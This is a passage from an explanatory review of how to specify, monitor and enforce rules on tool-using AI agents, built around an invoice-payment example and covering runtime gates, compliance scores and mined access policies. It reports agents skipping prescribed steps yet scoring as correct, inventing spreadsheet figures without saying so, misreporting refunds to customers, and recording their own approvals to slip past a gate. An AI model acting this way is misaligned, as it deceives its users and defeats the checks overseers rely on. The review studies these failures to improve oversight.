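This trace is more detailed than many logs of human work because it includes every step's data and result. But it omits anything the agent does without a tool. If the language model reads the invoice and the order and compares them in its own text, the trace records the two look-ups but not the comparison.

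A list of tool calls converts easily into an event log, so process mining works on agents too. Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth use it in *COMPASS* to improve an agent's prompt. Their agent answers questions about the semiconductor industry with three tools, which search a database, describe an entry and run a query. They asked it 69 questions ten times each and turned the 690 runs into an event log. They then compared the process models of successful and unsuccessful runs and wrote guidelines for the prompt, which can cover, for example, the order in which to use the tools. In the first round, the agent itself judged which runs were successful, so some wrong answers may have been counted as successes. The agent may also not follow the guidelines in its prompt.

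### Rules to enforce before a call and rules to judge at the end

Blocking calls can enforce "no payment without prior approval" but not "every invoice is eventually paid". Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if a trace can break it in a way that no later call could repair. An unapproved payment breaks the first rule irreparably, but an unpaid invoice doesn't break the second because a later call could still pay it.

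*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses four verdicts for a rule while a run is still in progress: permanently met, permanently broken, met for now, or not yet met. For a single invoice, the verdicts on the two rules change as follows.

| Trace so far | No payment without prior approval | The invoice is eventually paid |
|---|---|---|
| receive, match | met for now | not yet met |
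| receive, match, pay | broken for good | met for good |
| receive, match, approve | met for good | not yet met |
| receive, match, approve, pay | met for good | met for good |

Before each call, a checking program (a gate) adds the call to the trace and blocks the call if it would permanently break a rule. In the second row, the gate blocks the payment even though it would satisfy the other rule. When the run ends, "met for now" becomes a pass and "not yet met" becomes a violation.

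However, an invoice may take more than one run to process. An agent might request approval on Monday and stop, and another run might pay the invoice on Thursday. A checker that treats Monday's run as complete will wrongly report a missing payment. The company should therefore check this rule over the whole case instead of a single run. It should also set a deadline and allow the case to end in a rejection instead of a payment.

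If an agent misses the deadline for a required call, a run-time check has no call to block. A warning before the deadline would be more useful.

Xiao and colleagues also separate what the agent must do from what its environment must provide. If the approval service returns invalid data, their checker still stops the run but attributes the failure to the service. This would help a company decide whether to fix the agent or the service.

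### AgentLTL: one set of rules for scoring, blocking and training

AgentLTL uses the same kind of temporal logic as Declare. Its conditions test whether the agent called a tool, how often, in what order, with which arguments and with what result. A rule can also range over the values in a trace, which an agent that pays many invoices in one run needs if each invoice number in a payment must also appear in an earlier approval.

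For a finished run, the program calculates a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken constraints ÷ total weight of all constraints)

In Elkoussy and Perez's experiments, a program carried out each task correctly, recorded its own calls as a reference trace and derived six groups of constraints from it. Each constraint on the overall order of calls has a weight of 4. The weight is 3 for the order of two particular calls or for the number of calls to a tool, 2 for taking the right branch, 1.5 for arguments stated in the prompt and 1 for a call's exact arguments. Exact arguments have the lowest weight so that one early arithmetic mistake doesn't ruin the score.

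In the invoice log, for example, the reference trace could be "receive, match, approve, pay", with one constraint on the overall order, three on neighbouring pairs and four requiring exactly one call to each tool. The weights add up to 4 + 9 + 12 = 25.

| Run | Weight of broken constraints | Score |
|---|---|---|
| receive, match, approve, pay | 0 | 1 |
| receive, match, query, match, approve, pay | 3 | 0.88 |
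| receive, match, approve, pay, pay | 3 | 0.88 |
| receive, approve, match, pay | 7 | 0.72 |
| receive, match, pay | 13 | 0.48 |

The unapproved payment now scores worst, an improvement on the unweighted alignments. But asking about a discrepancy is penalized as heavily as paying twice, because each breaks one constraint on the number of calls. The benchmark avoids this problem by giving every task its own reference trace, which includes any extra steps the task needs, but a company has no such trace for an invoice that nobody has handled yet.

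#### Warning an agent or stopping it

The tasks are artificial. The tools have names like "tool_a" and do simple arithmetic, and a typical task is to fetch a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and add up the results. Elkoussy and Perez used twelve types of task, which required between 2 and 50 calls, and ran seven models 360 times each in three settings:

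- In the baseline, the agent works freely and the program scores the run afterwards.
- With block-and-warn, the program blocks a violating call and explains why. If the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, the program lets it through.
- With soft-block, the agent can't override the program, which ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
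|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Compliance fell slightly for the other two, which had the highest baseline scores. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Soft-block gave three models their lowest score, according to the paper's results table, although its text gives the number as four.

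Stopping an agent can be right despite the low scores under soft-block. A run that ends early misses the remaining steps, and the score counts each of them as a violation. If an invoice agent keeps trying to pay without approval, an unfinished run is the right result. Block-and-warn would be unsuitable because the agent could make the payment by asking twice. The agents in the experiment rarely insisted, but a company shouldn't rely on that for a payment.

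Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge. Suppose the agent first marks an invoice as paid in the ledger and then requests the transfer. If the program blocks only the transfer, the ledger shows a payment that never happened. The program therefore has to run its check before the agent makes the first of a set of linked calls.

#### Using the score for training

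The same score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simplified tasks. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the correctness of the answer, and a quarter for similarity to the reference trace. They tested the model on two types of task that they had excluded from training. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803.

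This test had only 39 tasks, so the model went from 3 correct answers to 18. In another test, with familiar types of task but new tool names, accuracy rose by about the same amount, so the model seems to have learned something about following procedures and not just a list of names. It is less clear how much of this came from rewarding compliance, since training also rewarded correct answers. The trained model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branches.

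### Agent-C and VIGIL

Two other systems check rules against a trace with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The two systems control different things and get their rules from different sources.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is producing a tool call. Its language can require one call before or after another, or restrict every call to a tool. In its notation, the approval rule would be

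Before(pay(invoice = i), True, approve(invoice = j), i == j)

A rule can also look up data that isn't in the trace. In one example, an online shop may refund an order only to the original payment method or a gift card, so Agent-C checks the payment method in the order database. The tools' developers have to supply each look-up.

Before a call goes through, the solver checks whether the trace with that call added could still continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. This catches problems that arise only from rules in combination. Suppose a company requires a match after every query but forbids matching once a manager has approved the invoice. Neither rule forbids a query after approval, but such a query would require a match that the second rule forbids. Agent-C would reject the query, while a program that checks each rule separately would allow it and leave the agent unable to satisfy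 both rules.

When Agent-C rejects a call, it makes the model generate another one. It can go back to the part of the call that caused the problem if the model is open-weight, but has to prompt the model again if the model is only available through a company's interface. If the agent tries to finish before completing a required step, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error, but it can't complete the step itself.

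*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from skills, the packages of written instructions and tools that agents load. A language model translates the limits in a skill's instructions into formal rules, and the solver applies them without further judgement by a model. The rules can forbid an action, require one before or after another, or forbid one until something else has happened. They can also require two steps to concern the same item, so approving invoice 4071 doesn't permit paying invoice 4072. VIGIL blocks a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a precondition, and checks at the end of the run whether any required action is still undone.

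| | Agent-C | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|
| What rules can use | Order of calls, arguments, earlier results, data looked up in the tools | Order of calls, arguments, results, success or failure of a call |
| Source of the rules | Researchers' translation of a written policy | A language model's translation of written instructions |
| Guarantee | Every call that it allows keeps the trace compliant with the formal rules | The same trace and formal rules always give the same verdict |
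| Main assumption | Nothing else changes the tools' data during the run | The trace contains every relevant action |
| Main result | 100% of runs complied | 69 of 72 violating runs detected, with 8 false alarms in 80 harmless runs |

The two results aren't comparable. Agent-C's 100% follows largely from its design, because the evaluation measured compliance with the same policy the system enforced. VIGIL's result includes mistakes in translating the instructions.

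Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark where agents serve the customers of a shop and an airline. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary shop tasks and 70% of airline tasks. In 17 further shop tasks, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the policy, and the agent took the harmful action in five of them without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C also raised the share of ordinary shop tasks that the agent completed within the policy from 76.5% to 80.5%. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, tasks took 44% longer on average under Agent-C than without any restrictions.

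Agent-C's guarantee is weaker for policies that require the customer's confirmation. The researchers added a tool that records the confirmation in the trace, but the agent calls this tool itself. Agent-C can guarantee that the agent called the tool before acting, but not that the customer had agreed. An invoice agent that could record its own approvals would have the same loophole.

VIGIL's mistakes show two other weaknesses. In one run, an agent called a script that created an archive without encrypting it and then deleted the original file. The instructions required a check between those two steps, but both happened inside the script, so the trace contained only one call. In another run, the instructions limited bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk" when it wrote the rule, so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment.

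Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills, using stand-ins for external programs to prevent real damage. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. In one case, the instructions for a Databricks tool required the agent to stop if the installed version was too old, but the agent continued after its version check failed. About a quarter of the alerts were false, which is acceptable in a report for a reviewer but would be a nuisance if each false alert delayed a payment.

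### Correct answers without the prescribed steps

Checking only whether an agent's results are right isn't enough, as *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) shows. The study ran 15,475 trials of four open-weight models on tasks from 13 domains. The tasks came from SOP-Bench, a set of more than 2,000 business tasks with simulated tools and procedures written by experts.

One domain, "know your business", requires the agent to verify a company with a series of tools. When the models received the whole procedure in their prompt, 31% to 49% of their correct answers came from runs that bypassed it. According to the paper's introduction, these runs used none of the prescribed tools, but the paper's measure counts a run as bypassing the procedure if it called fewer than half of them. An agent that approves an honest company without checking it gets the right answer, but it would also approve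 a dishonest one.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether an agent followed its procedure. In one excluded domain, a faulty simulated tool for inspecting packages gave the wrong barcode result in 62 of 150 cases. With the whole procedure in its prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57% by ignoring the tool and reading the barcode result from the task data. It scored 45% when it followed the procedure faithfully.

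#### Releasing one step at a time

Schabert and Peters tested an alternative in which a server gives the agent one instruction and waits for a report that the step is complete before giving the next. The table compares this with putting the whole procedure in the prompt. A run counts as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools.

| Model | Followed the procedure, whole prompt | Followed the procedure, step by step | Change in accuracy |
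|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points |

Correct answers from runs that bypassed the procedure fell from between 2.1% and 4.5% of all trials to 0.3% or less, but accuracy also fell for the three more capable models. Ministral's accuracy rose slightly, possibly by chance, while the share of its answers that were both correct and reached by following the procedure rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. The method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much because the model had to process the growing conversation again at every step.

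Giving agents instructions one step at a time helped most where they had been ignoring the instructions, and did worst where the procedure branched and the agent needed to look ahead. In video classification, the share of answers that were correct and followed the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points.

The measure of whether an agent followed the procedure is weak because it is based only on the names of the tools used. An agent that pays first and requests approval afterwards gets a full score. The threshold of one half is also generous. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the improvement reversed for two models, with GLM 5 falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. They argue that these stricter figures aren't reliable either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each task needs and the result depends on how the list is reconstructed.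 There is therefore good evidence that step-by-step delivery keeps the small model to a procedure, but it's uncertain whether it does so for the more capable models.

The server also accepts the agent's report that a step is complete. Using the server for invoices would make the agent less likely to skip a match, but a payment would still need a gate that checks for the approval itself.

#### Violations in what agents say

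Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found a similar problem in τ-bench. They re-examined runs that the benchmark had counted as successful and checked whether the agent had also followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of these runs failed at least one of the six checks. With the checks applied, GPT-5's success rate in the retail domain fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral Large 3's from 68% to 16%.

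GPT-5 was the judge and also one of the three models tested. The researchers checked all 131 airline successes that it rejected and agreed with about 94% to 95% of those decisions. This shows that few of the reported violations were false, but it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

Many of these violations would get past a gate on tool calls. In the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Most of the others were false or misleading statements, such as a wrong refund amount. For an invoice agent, a gate can stop an unapproved payment but not an email telling a supplier that the money is on its way.

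### What mined rules would need

None of these systems took its rules from a log of human work. People wrote the rules, a language model translated them from human-written documents, or a program derived them from a reference run. PM4AA did give its agents some constraints mined from a project's history, but no agent in its tests had a chance to break one. The results above show that a program can enforce precise rules on an agent, but not whether mined rules would be good enough to enforce.

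A mined rule refers to activities in a human log, so someone has to match those activities to the agent's tool calls. This is difficult even for the five activities in the invoice log.

| Activity in the log | What the agent's trace may contain | What someone has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | A call that opens the invoice | Whether opening an invoice also registers it |
| Match | Two look-ups and no comparison | Which tool makes the comparison and records the result |
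| Query | A general "send message" call | Which messages count as queries |
| Approve | A request, followed by an answer | How to identify a genuine approval by the right person |
| Pay | A payment call, a status change or a script | Every route by which money can leave |

The row for "approve" is the easiest to get wrong. In the human log, "approve" means that a manager gave approval, but the agent's nearest equivalent is requesting it. If someone matches the two by name, the agent may pay as soon as it has asked. The row for "pay" can miss payments it should catch, because a rule on the payment tool doesn't block payments the agent makes through a script.

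To check the conditions in a rule, a gate also needs the relevant data at the moment of the call. An analyst studying old cases can look up the standing approval for the rent later, but a gate needs it before allowing or blocking the payment. When Li and colleagues removed the arguments of calls from VIGIL's data, the share of violations it detected fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. The data must also stay correct until the payment goes through. A manager could withdraw an approval between the check and the payment, and the agent would still pay, unless the system does both in a single operation.

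A company could compare its mined rules with its manual by adapting a technique for testing written rules from *MANTRA* (2026). In that paper, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues have a language model read a manual and separately produce a set of checks for a task and a model of what the manual allows. A solver then looks for traces that one accepts and the other rejects, and these disagreements show what needs repair. A model mined from the full invoice log, for example, would accept "receive, match, pay", but a manual that requires approval would not allow it. The process owner would then decide whether that sequence should be allowed.

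Finally, a gate must allow or block every call, but a mined rule may have held in only 95% of cases. Before connecting the gate to the agent, the company can run it on old invoices to see which payments it would have blocked. With "approve before pay", the gate would have stopped the five unapproved payments, so the company could add any missing exception before the gate stops the agent from paying the rent.

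## What logs of human work cannot specify

Running a gate on old invoices shows which past payments it would have blocked. But those invoices record only what clerks did, and an agent may try things no clerk ever tried. This problem remains even if the log has no errors and someone has explained every recorded deviation.

### Actions that nobody took

The table lists three actions that never occur in the invented invoice log, with a possible reason for each.

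| Missing action | Why no clerk took it | What the agent's specification should say |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Company policy forbids it. | Forbidden |
| Reject an invoice | No bad invoice arrived. | Allowed |
| Read all of a supplier's contracts before each payment | It would take a person days. | The owner has to decide, because some contracts may be confidential. |

The log has a count of zero for all three, so no algorithm can tell them apart from the log alone.

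Computer security has a similar problem with access policies, which list the operations that each account may perform. Under the principle of least privilege, an account should have only the permissions its job requires, but most have far more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Several tools therefore use activity logs to find permissions that nobody needs. For example, AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a service that writes a policy template from the permissions an account used between two dates.

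Access control policies can be too tight, which stops people from doing their jobs, or too loose. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that tightens an existing policy as far as possible while still allowing every request in the log. They argue that if nobody has used a permission, it is "probably not necessary". They applied the tool to 11 real roles at Amazon, using three months of logs. It removed 76% of the permitted actions on average, and cut one role from 235 actions to two.

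To find out whether the new policies were too tight, D'Antoni and colleagues generated them from only the first part of each log and tested them on the whole log. One role's policy allowed only 62% of the requests when generated from the first 10% of the log, but every policy allowed all of them when generated from the first half. Requests were denied because some roles created resources first and only later deleted them or moved data elsewhere. Three months is too short to include work that happens once a year, so an invoice agent with a policy generated from spring logs might be unable to close the accounts in December.

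The test didn't measure whether the policies were too loose. In the paper's example, a teacher wants to stop teaching assistants from overwriting students' work and from looking at other groups' submissions. The tightened policy prevents the overwriting, but assistants can still download any file in that term's folder.

Sanders and Yue (2019) measured both kinds of error in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*. They used 4.7 million events from 38 people at a software company over 16 months, and tested each policy on the period after the one used to build it. A policy was too tight if it denied a permission that someone tried to use in the test period, and too loose if it granted one that nobody used. Their score summarises the trade-off between the two errors, and a perfect score is 1. Policies based on details such as the user, the type of resource and the circumstances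 scored 0.997, compared with 0.927 for policies based only on roles.

The definition of "too loose" counts any unused permission as a mistake, so permission to restore a backup would be an error in any month without a disk failure. A low error rate can also mean many unnecessary permissions. One version of the test had 510 million possible combinations of user, action and circumstances, so wrongly allowing 1% of them would grant about five million. Sanders and Yue left out automated accounts because their behaviour was so consistent that writing policies for them was easy. An agent that chooses its own steps may be harder to predict than those accounts.

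Sparse logs give worse results. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) reports tests on Amazon access logs that contained only about 7% of all possible requests. The mined policies correctly authorised 40% to 80% of future requests. They wrongly granted fewer than 5%, but only because the researchers excluded policies with a higher rate. The paper concludes that an administrator must decide how to treat requests that the log hardly covers.

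The best remedy is probably to ask the owner about any action missing from the logs. In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) make this easier by using a language model to translate mined rules into plain language for managers to check and correct. A manager may then discover an old setting that nobody documented. But a summary of mined rules won't include rejecting invoices if nobody ever rejected one, so the manager also needs a list of everything the agent's tools can do.

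Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent should start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing costs more as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of powers. The multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has. One such combination is exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change records. With one of the three, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The agent can't get the third at any price. An invoice agent that reads suppliers' invoices, sees their bank details and sends payments would need all three, so the company would have to divide the work between separate sessions.

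Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested this proposal. It would at least let an agent request a permission that clerks never used, but someone would still have to judge the request properly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

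### Missing reasons, authority and restraint

Suppose clerks pay one small supplier within two days and all the others after thirty. The contract may require this, or the supplier may offer a discount for early payment. Or a clerk may have started paying early to help the supplier through a difficult winter three years ago, and the practice continued. The log doesn't show which reason applies, and an agent that learns the two-day rule will keep following it after the reason has gone. Screen recordings don't solve this, because an expert's unstated assumptions may be barely visible in them or missing altogether, as Reintjes and colleagues point out.

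Records of authority are often just as incomplete. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), even a log of each action, its time and whether the system permitted it can't establish that the person or agent had valid authority, because someone may have revoked that authority or it may have covered a different task. The log also can't show whether a human had the power and time to intervene. These gaps may partly explain why readers of the PM4AA specifications found it hard to tell when the agents could act alone.

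A company can add more of the missing information to future logs. Each payment could include a link to the approval it relied on, with the dates and amounts the approval covered, and clerks could enter a short reason when they depart from the usual procedure. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns against keeping everything, because detailed logs can expose private records and workers' activities to people who don't need to see them. It suggests giving each reader only the part of the record they need.

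Restraint is even harder to record. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu et al., 2026) gives the example of a manager who asks an agent to schedule a meeting about an employee's resignation. If the agent puts the purpose in the title of a shared calendar invitation, colleagues may learn about the resignation too early. An experienced assistant would call the meeting "catch-up". The log entry would look like any other catch-up, with no sign that the assistant chose the title to protect someone.

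The benchmark has 110 harmless requests of this kind in nine simulated workplaces, and four models tried each one five times. GPT-6 Astra avoided unsafe actions in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. These figures don't represent ordinary office work, because the researchers built the benchmark from tasks on which an earlier model had usually acted unsafely. But they also counted an attempt as safe if the agent stopped and asked the user, so the percentages overstate how many tasks the agents completed safely.

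Agents often behave better when someone states the rule. *NormAct* (2026) tested simulated robots on household norms. The robots avoided private rooms in 0.7% of runs when nobody mentioned the norm and in 71.3% when the instructions stated it. Compliance with a norm about washing used dishes rose from 0% to 42.7%. However, the robots waited their turn in a queue slightly less often with a specific rule than with a general hint.

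*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could learn unstated rules by watching others. It used invented norms that no model could have known beforehand, such as which door to leave by or how to form a queue. The agent spent 200 steps among five to nine simulated characters in a place such as a café. It could see what everyone did, and a red cross appeared on anyone who broke the norm. The agent then had to complete new tasks there and elsewhere without breaking the norm. The strongest model did this in 55.3% of episodes.

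The models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations, but they learned little from other characters' behaviour or punishments. A log of human work records other people's behaviour and usually contains no red crosses. Real workplace norms are less arbitrary than the invented ones, so models may guess some of them, but a company shouldn't expect an agent to work out from a log what clerks refrain from doing. It would be better to ask the clerks questions such as "What would get a new colleague into trouble here?" and write down the answers as prohibitions.

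### People and agents work differently

Even a complete record of how people work may be a poor guide for an agent that works differently. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025) compared human and agent workflows on 16 long tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. By the paper's estimate, these five skills are relevant to 287 US occupations that use computers and to 71.9% of the daily tasks in them. Three qualified freelancers did each task with whatever software they liked, which gave 48 human recordings. Four agents also did every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with two different models.

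A program divided each recording into steps, and a language model named the steps so that the researchers could match them. At the top level, people and agents shared 83% of their steps, and the matching steps were nearly always in the same order. But people mostly used graphical programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote code. The agents' rate of code use was 93.8%, and they wrote code even for visual work such as designing a web page. At the next level of detail, 34.9% of the agents' steps matched those of people who also wrote programs, but only 7.1% matched those of people who didn't.

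The agents were faster and cheaper than people, but their work was worse. Their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without telling anyone. On tasks that both people and agents completed, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. The OpenHands figures don't include the cost of checking its work, which could be expensive if the agent invents figures.

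The agents in that study used models from 2024 and 2025, so its findings about quality are out of date. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of a set of 690 workplace tasks in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. The 2026 agent, Claude Fable 5, still caused harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks. The reported results don't include human workers, so they can't show whether agents have closed the gap with them.

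The preference for code may also be weaker now, since some agents are built to work through the screen. In *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), the best screen-based agent completed 59.1% of 440 tasks, and the best command-line agent completed 48.2%. Screen-based agents did better where buttons and menus set out the steps, as in presentations and communication. Command-line agents were often at least as good when they could edit a structured file directly.

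But newer studies also find that agents and people differ in the details of their work. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, labelled the same recordings at four levels, from single clicks up to goals. On a 100-point similarity scale, sighted people's patterns of clicks and keystrokes scored 86.2 against one another's and 42.8 against those of an agent that also used a mouse and keyboard. For methods, such as opening or editing a file, the scores were 76.8 and 73.5. The agent reached the usual final goal in 96.7% of its runs but often left out secondary goals that people pursued, such as looking for help or closing extra windows.

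Agents are also more consistent than people. *Beyond Task Completion: Measuring Interaction Cost in Terminal User Interfaces* (2026) compared the keys that people and an agent pressed in text-based programs. Two runs by the agent had similarity scores between about 74 and 86 out of 100, depending on the measure. Two people scored about 29 for exact keys and 63 for types of key. Consistency makes an agent easier to test, but it also lets a mistake in the agent's usual approach affect every case, whereas clerks tend to make different mistakes.

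For these reasons, a rule based on human steps can restrict the wrong thing. Suppose a clerk opens an invoice, then its purchase order in another window, compares them line by line and clicks "match". An agent may instead compare 500 invoices with their purchase orders in one program. The sequence in which the clerk opened the windows doesn't matter for this comparison. But while reading the invoice, the clerk may have noticed an odd letterhead or an unfamiliar bank account. The log contains only "match", so an agent can satisfy the rule "match before pay" without making the check that caught forged invoices.

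Human limits can also serve as safeguards that nobody needed to write down. A clerk who handles forty invoices a day can't send five thousand wrong payments in a morning, so the company may never have limited how many payments can be sent. An agent needs that limit, and it may need others on running scripts and on reading files that no clerk would have time to open. The specification should therefore state what must be true before money moves, for example that the amount matches the order and the bank account is the verified one, and let the agent choose how to check.

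Copying people's steps sometimes helps. In a small demonstration by Wang and colleagues, an agent read scanned bills correctly after seeing how a person had gone through them one at a time. Human steps didn't help an agent that couldn't find its way through a set of folders. It probably already knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out.

### Outcomes of choices that nobody made

A company may want to remove a step that slows the agent down, or to know whether a step everyone takes is necessary. The log records what happened when people took the step, but not what would have happened if they had skipped it, which researchers call the *counterfactual* outcome. All 100 invoices in the invented log were matched before payment, so the log can't show what happens when an invoice is paid without a match.

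If people sometimes skipped a step, the log contains some evidence of the step's effect, but simply comparing cases with and without it can be misleading. Suppose a larger log has 10,000 invoices, and clerks mostly skipped approval for suppliers they knew.

| Supplier | Approved: wrong payments | Not approved: wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 8 of 4,000 (0.2%) | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) |
| New | 98 of 4,900 (2%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
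| All | 106 of 8,900 (1.2%) | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) |

Within each group of suppliers, payments without approval went wrong more often. They look safer in the bottom row only because most of them went to known suppliers.

Causal methods try to correct for such differences. The simplest calculates the risk separately for each group and then weights it by the group's share of all invoices:

risk of a policy = Σ (share of invoices in group g) × (risk in group g under that policy)

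Half of the invoices come from each group. If every invoice needed approval, the estimated risk would be 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.1%. If none did, it would be 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.2%. On these figures, approval prevents about two wrong payments per hundred invoices.

This estimate depends on the log containing everything that influenced both the clerks' choice and the risk. If clerks also skipped approval when an invoice looked familiar, and nobody recorded the reason, approval probably prevents more wrong payments than estimated. The estimate also relies heavily on six wrong payments to new suppliers. If clerks had never skipped approval for new suppliers, that cell of the table would be empty and the formula couldn't be used.

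An experiment gives better evidence. The company could choose some small invoices at random, pay them without approval and compare the results. This is reasonable for a step that may only waste time, but not for a check against serious fraud. An accidental change can sometimes replace an experiment, for example if the approval system broke down for a week and the company had to pay suppliers anyway. Even then, the analyst has to consider whether that week was unusual in other ways.

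Another possibility is simulation, in which a program can run the same artificial case twice, once with the step and once without it. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two projects that use artificial cases to test policies for intervening in a process. SimBank provides a simulator in which the outcome of every alternative is known, and ProCause studies generators that learn from data. Such simulations are useful for comparing methods, because researchers can check an estimate against the simulator's true answer. But if the builder of an invoice simulator assumes that matching catches 90% of forged invoices, the simulation will show that matching is valuable. That result comes from the assumption, so it isn't evidence about the company's real invoices.

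### Changing processes and the agent's own traces

A rule that is correct when someone mines it can be wrong a year later because laws change, staff leave, and companies buy new software. Process miners call such changes *drift*. Drift can be sudden, as when a new approval limit takes effect on 1 January, or gradual, as when new clerks slowly replace old ones. It can also be seasonal.

To detect drift, a program divides the log into periods, calculates the same statistics for each and looks for changes that are unlikely to be chance. *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* does this by tracking how well each Declare constraint holds over time and grouping those that change together. For example, suppose clerks queried 30 of 1,000 invoices in March and 60 of 1,000 in April. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur only about once in a thousand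 comparisons. If they had queried 3 of 100 and then 6 of 100, the percentages would be the same, but the difference could easily be chance. Longer periods give more reliable results, but they delay the warning, and the agent may follow an outdated rule thousands of times in the meantime.

If a company tests 200 rules every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it should expect about ten false alarms a month even if nothing changes. Even when an alarm is real, someone has to find out why behaviour changed. Queries may have doubled because a supplier started making mistakes, because management lowered the tolerance, or because a software update began recording phone calls as queries. Only the lower tolerance should change the agent's rules. When management officially changes a policy, the company should update the specification directly, without waiting for people's behaviour to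 change.

An agent makes this harder because its actions enter the next log. In the invented log, a match came before approval in 93.7% of the approved invoices, which may have been only a habit. Suppose a developer makes the agent always match first, and the agent handles 900 of the next 1,000 invoices while clerks handle the other 100 as before. If a manager approves all 1,000, the rule now holds for (900 + 93.7) / 1,000, or 99.4%, of them. The rule would now pass a 95% threshold that it failed last year, although the company has learned nothing new about whether the order matters.

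If an agent wrongly learns that approval is optional for some suppliers, it will soon produce hundreds of successful payments without approval, and a program that mines its logs may treat skipping approval as established practice. Useful exceptions can also disappear. An agent that cannot query invoices will leave a log without queries, which then seems to confirm that the option is unnecessary.

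Calvanese and colleagues nevertheless want agents to learn from their own experience. They distinguish *adaptation*, a temporary change for one case, from *evolution*, a lasting change to the process. If an adaptation works repeatedly, it becomes a candidate for the process model and the agent's frame. They say that such changes require statistical checks, careful deployment and methods for separating causes from coincidences. Meeting these sensible requirements can't establish that the agent had permission to make the adaptation. The proposal by Parkinson and colleagues has a similar risk. Repeated requests for a permission can lead the owner to grant it permanently, so an agent may eventually gain excessive permissions by continuing to ask for them.

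To limit the problem, a company can label every event as the work of a person or of a particular version of an agent. It can then exclude the agent's events when it mines rules about what is permitted, and still use them to find delays and errors. It could also have people handle a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposals, to provide a fresh comparison. This costs money, and people may lose skill if they rarely do the work. No new rule should take effect just because its statistics have improved.

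### A proposal for governed action

The agenda that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026 tries to deal with several of these gaps together. They want process mining to produce recommendations about particular actions, with enough information to decide whether an agent should take them. Each recommendation would include:

- the proposed action;
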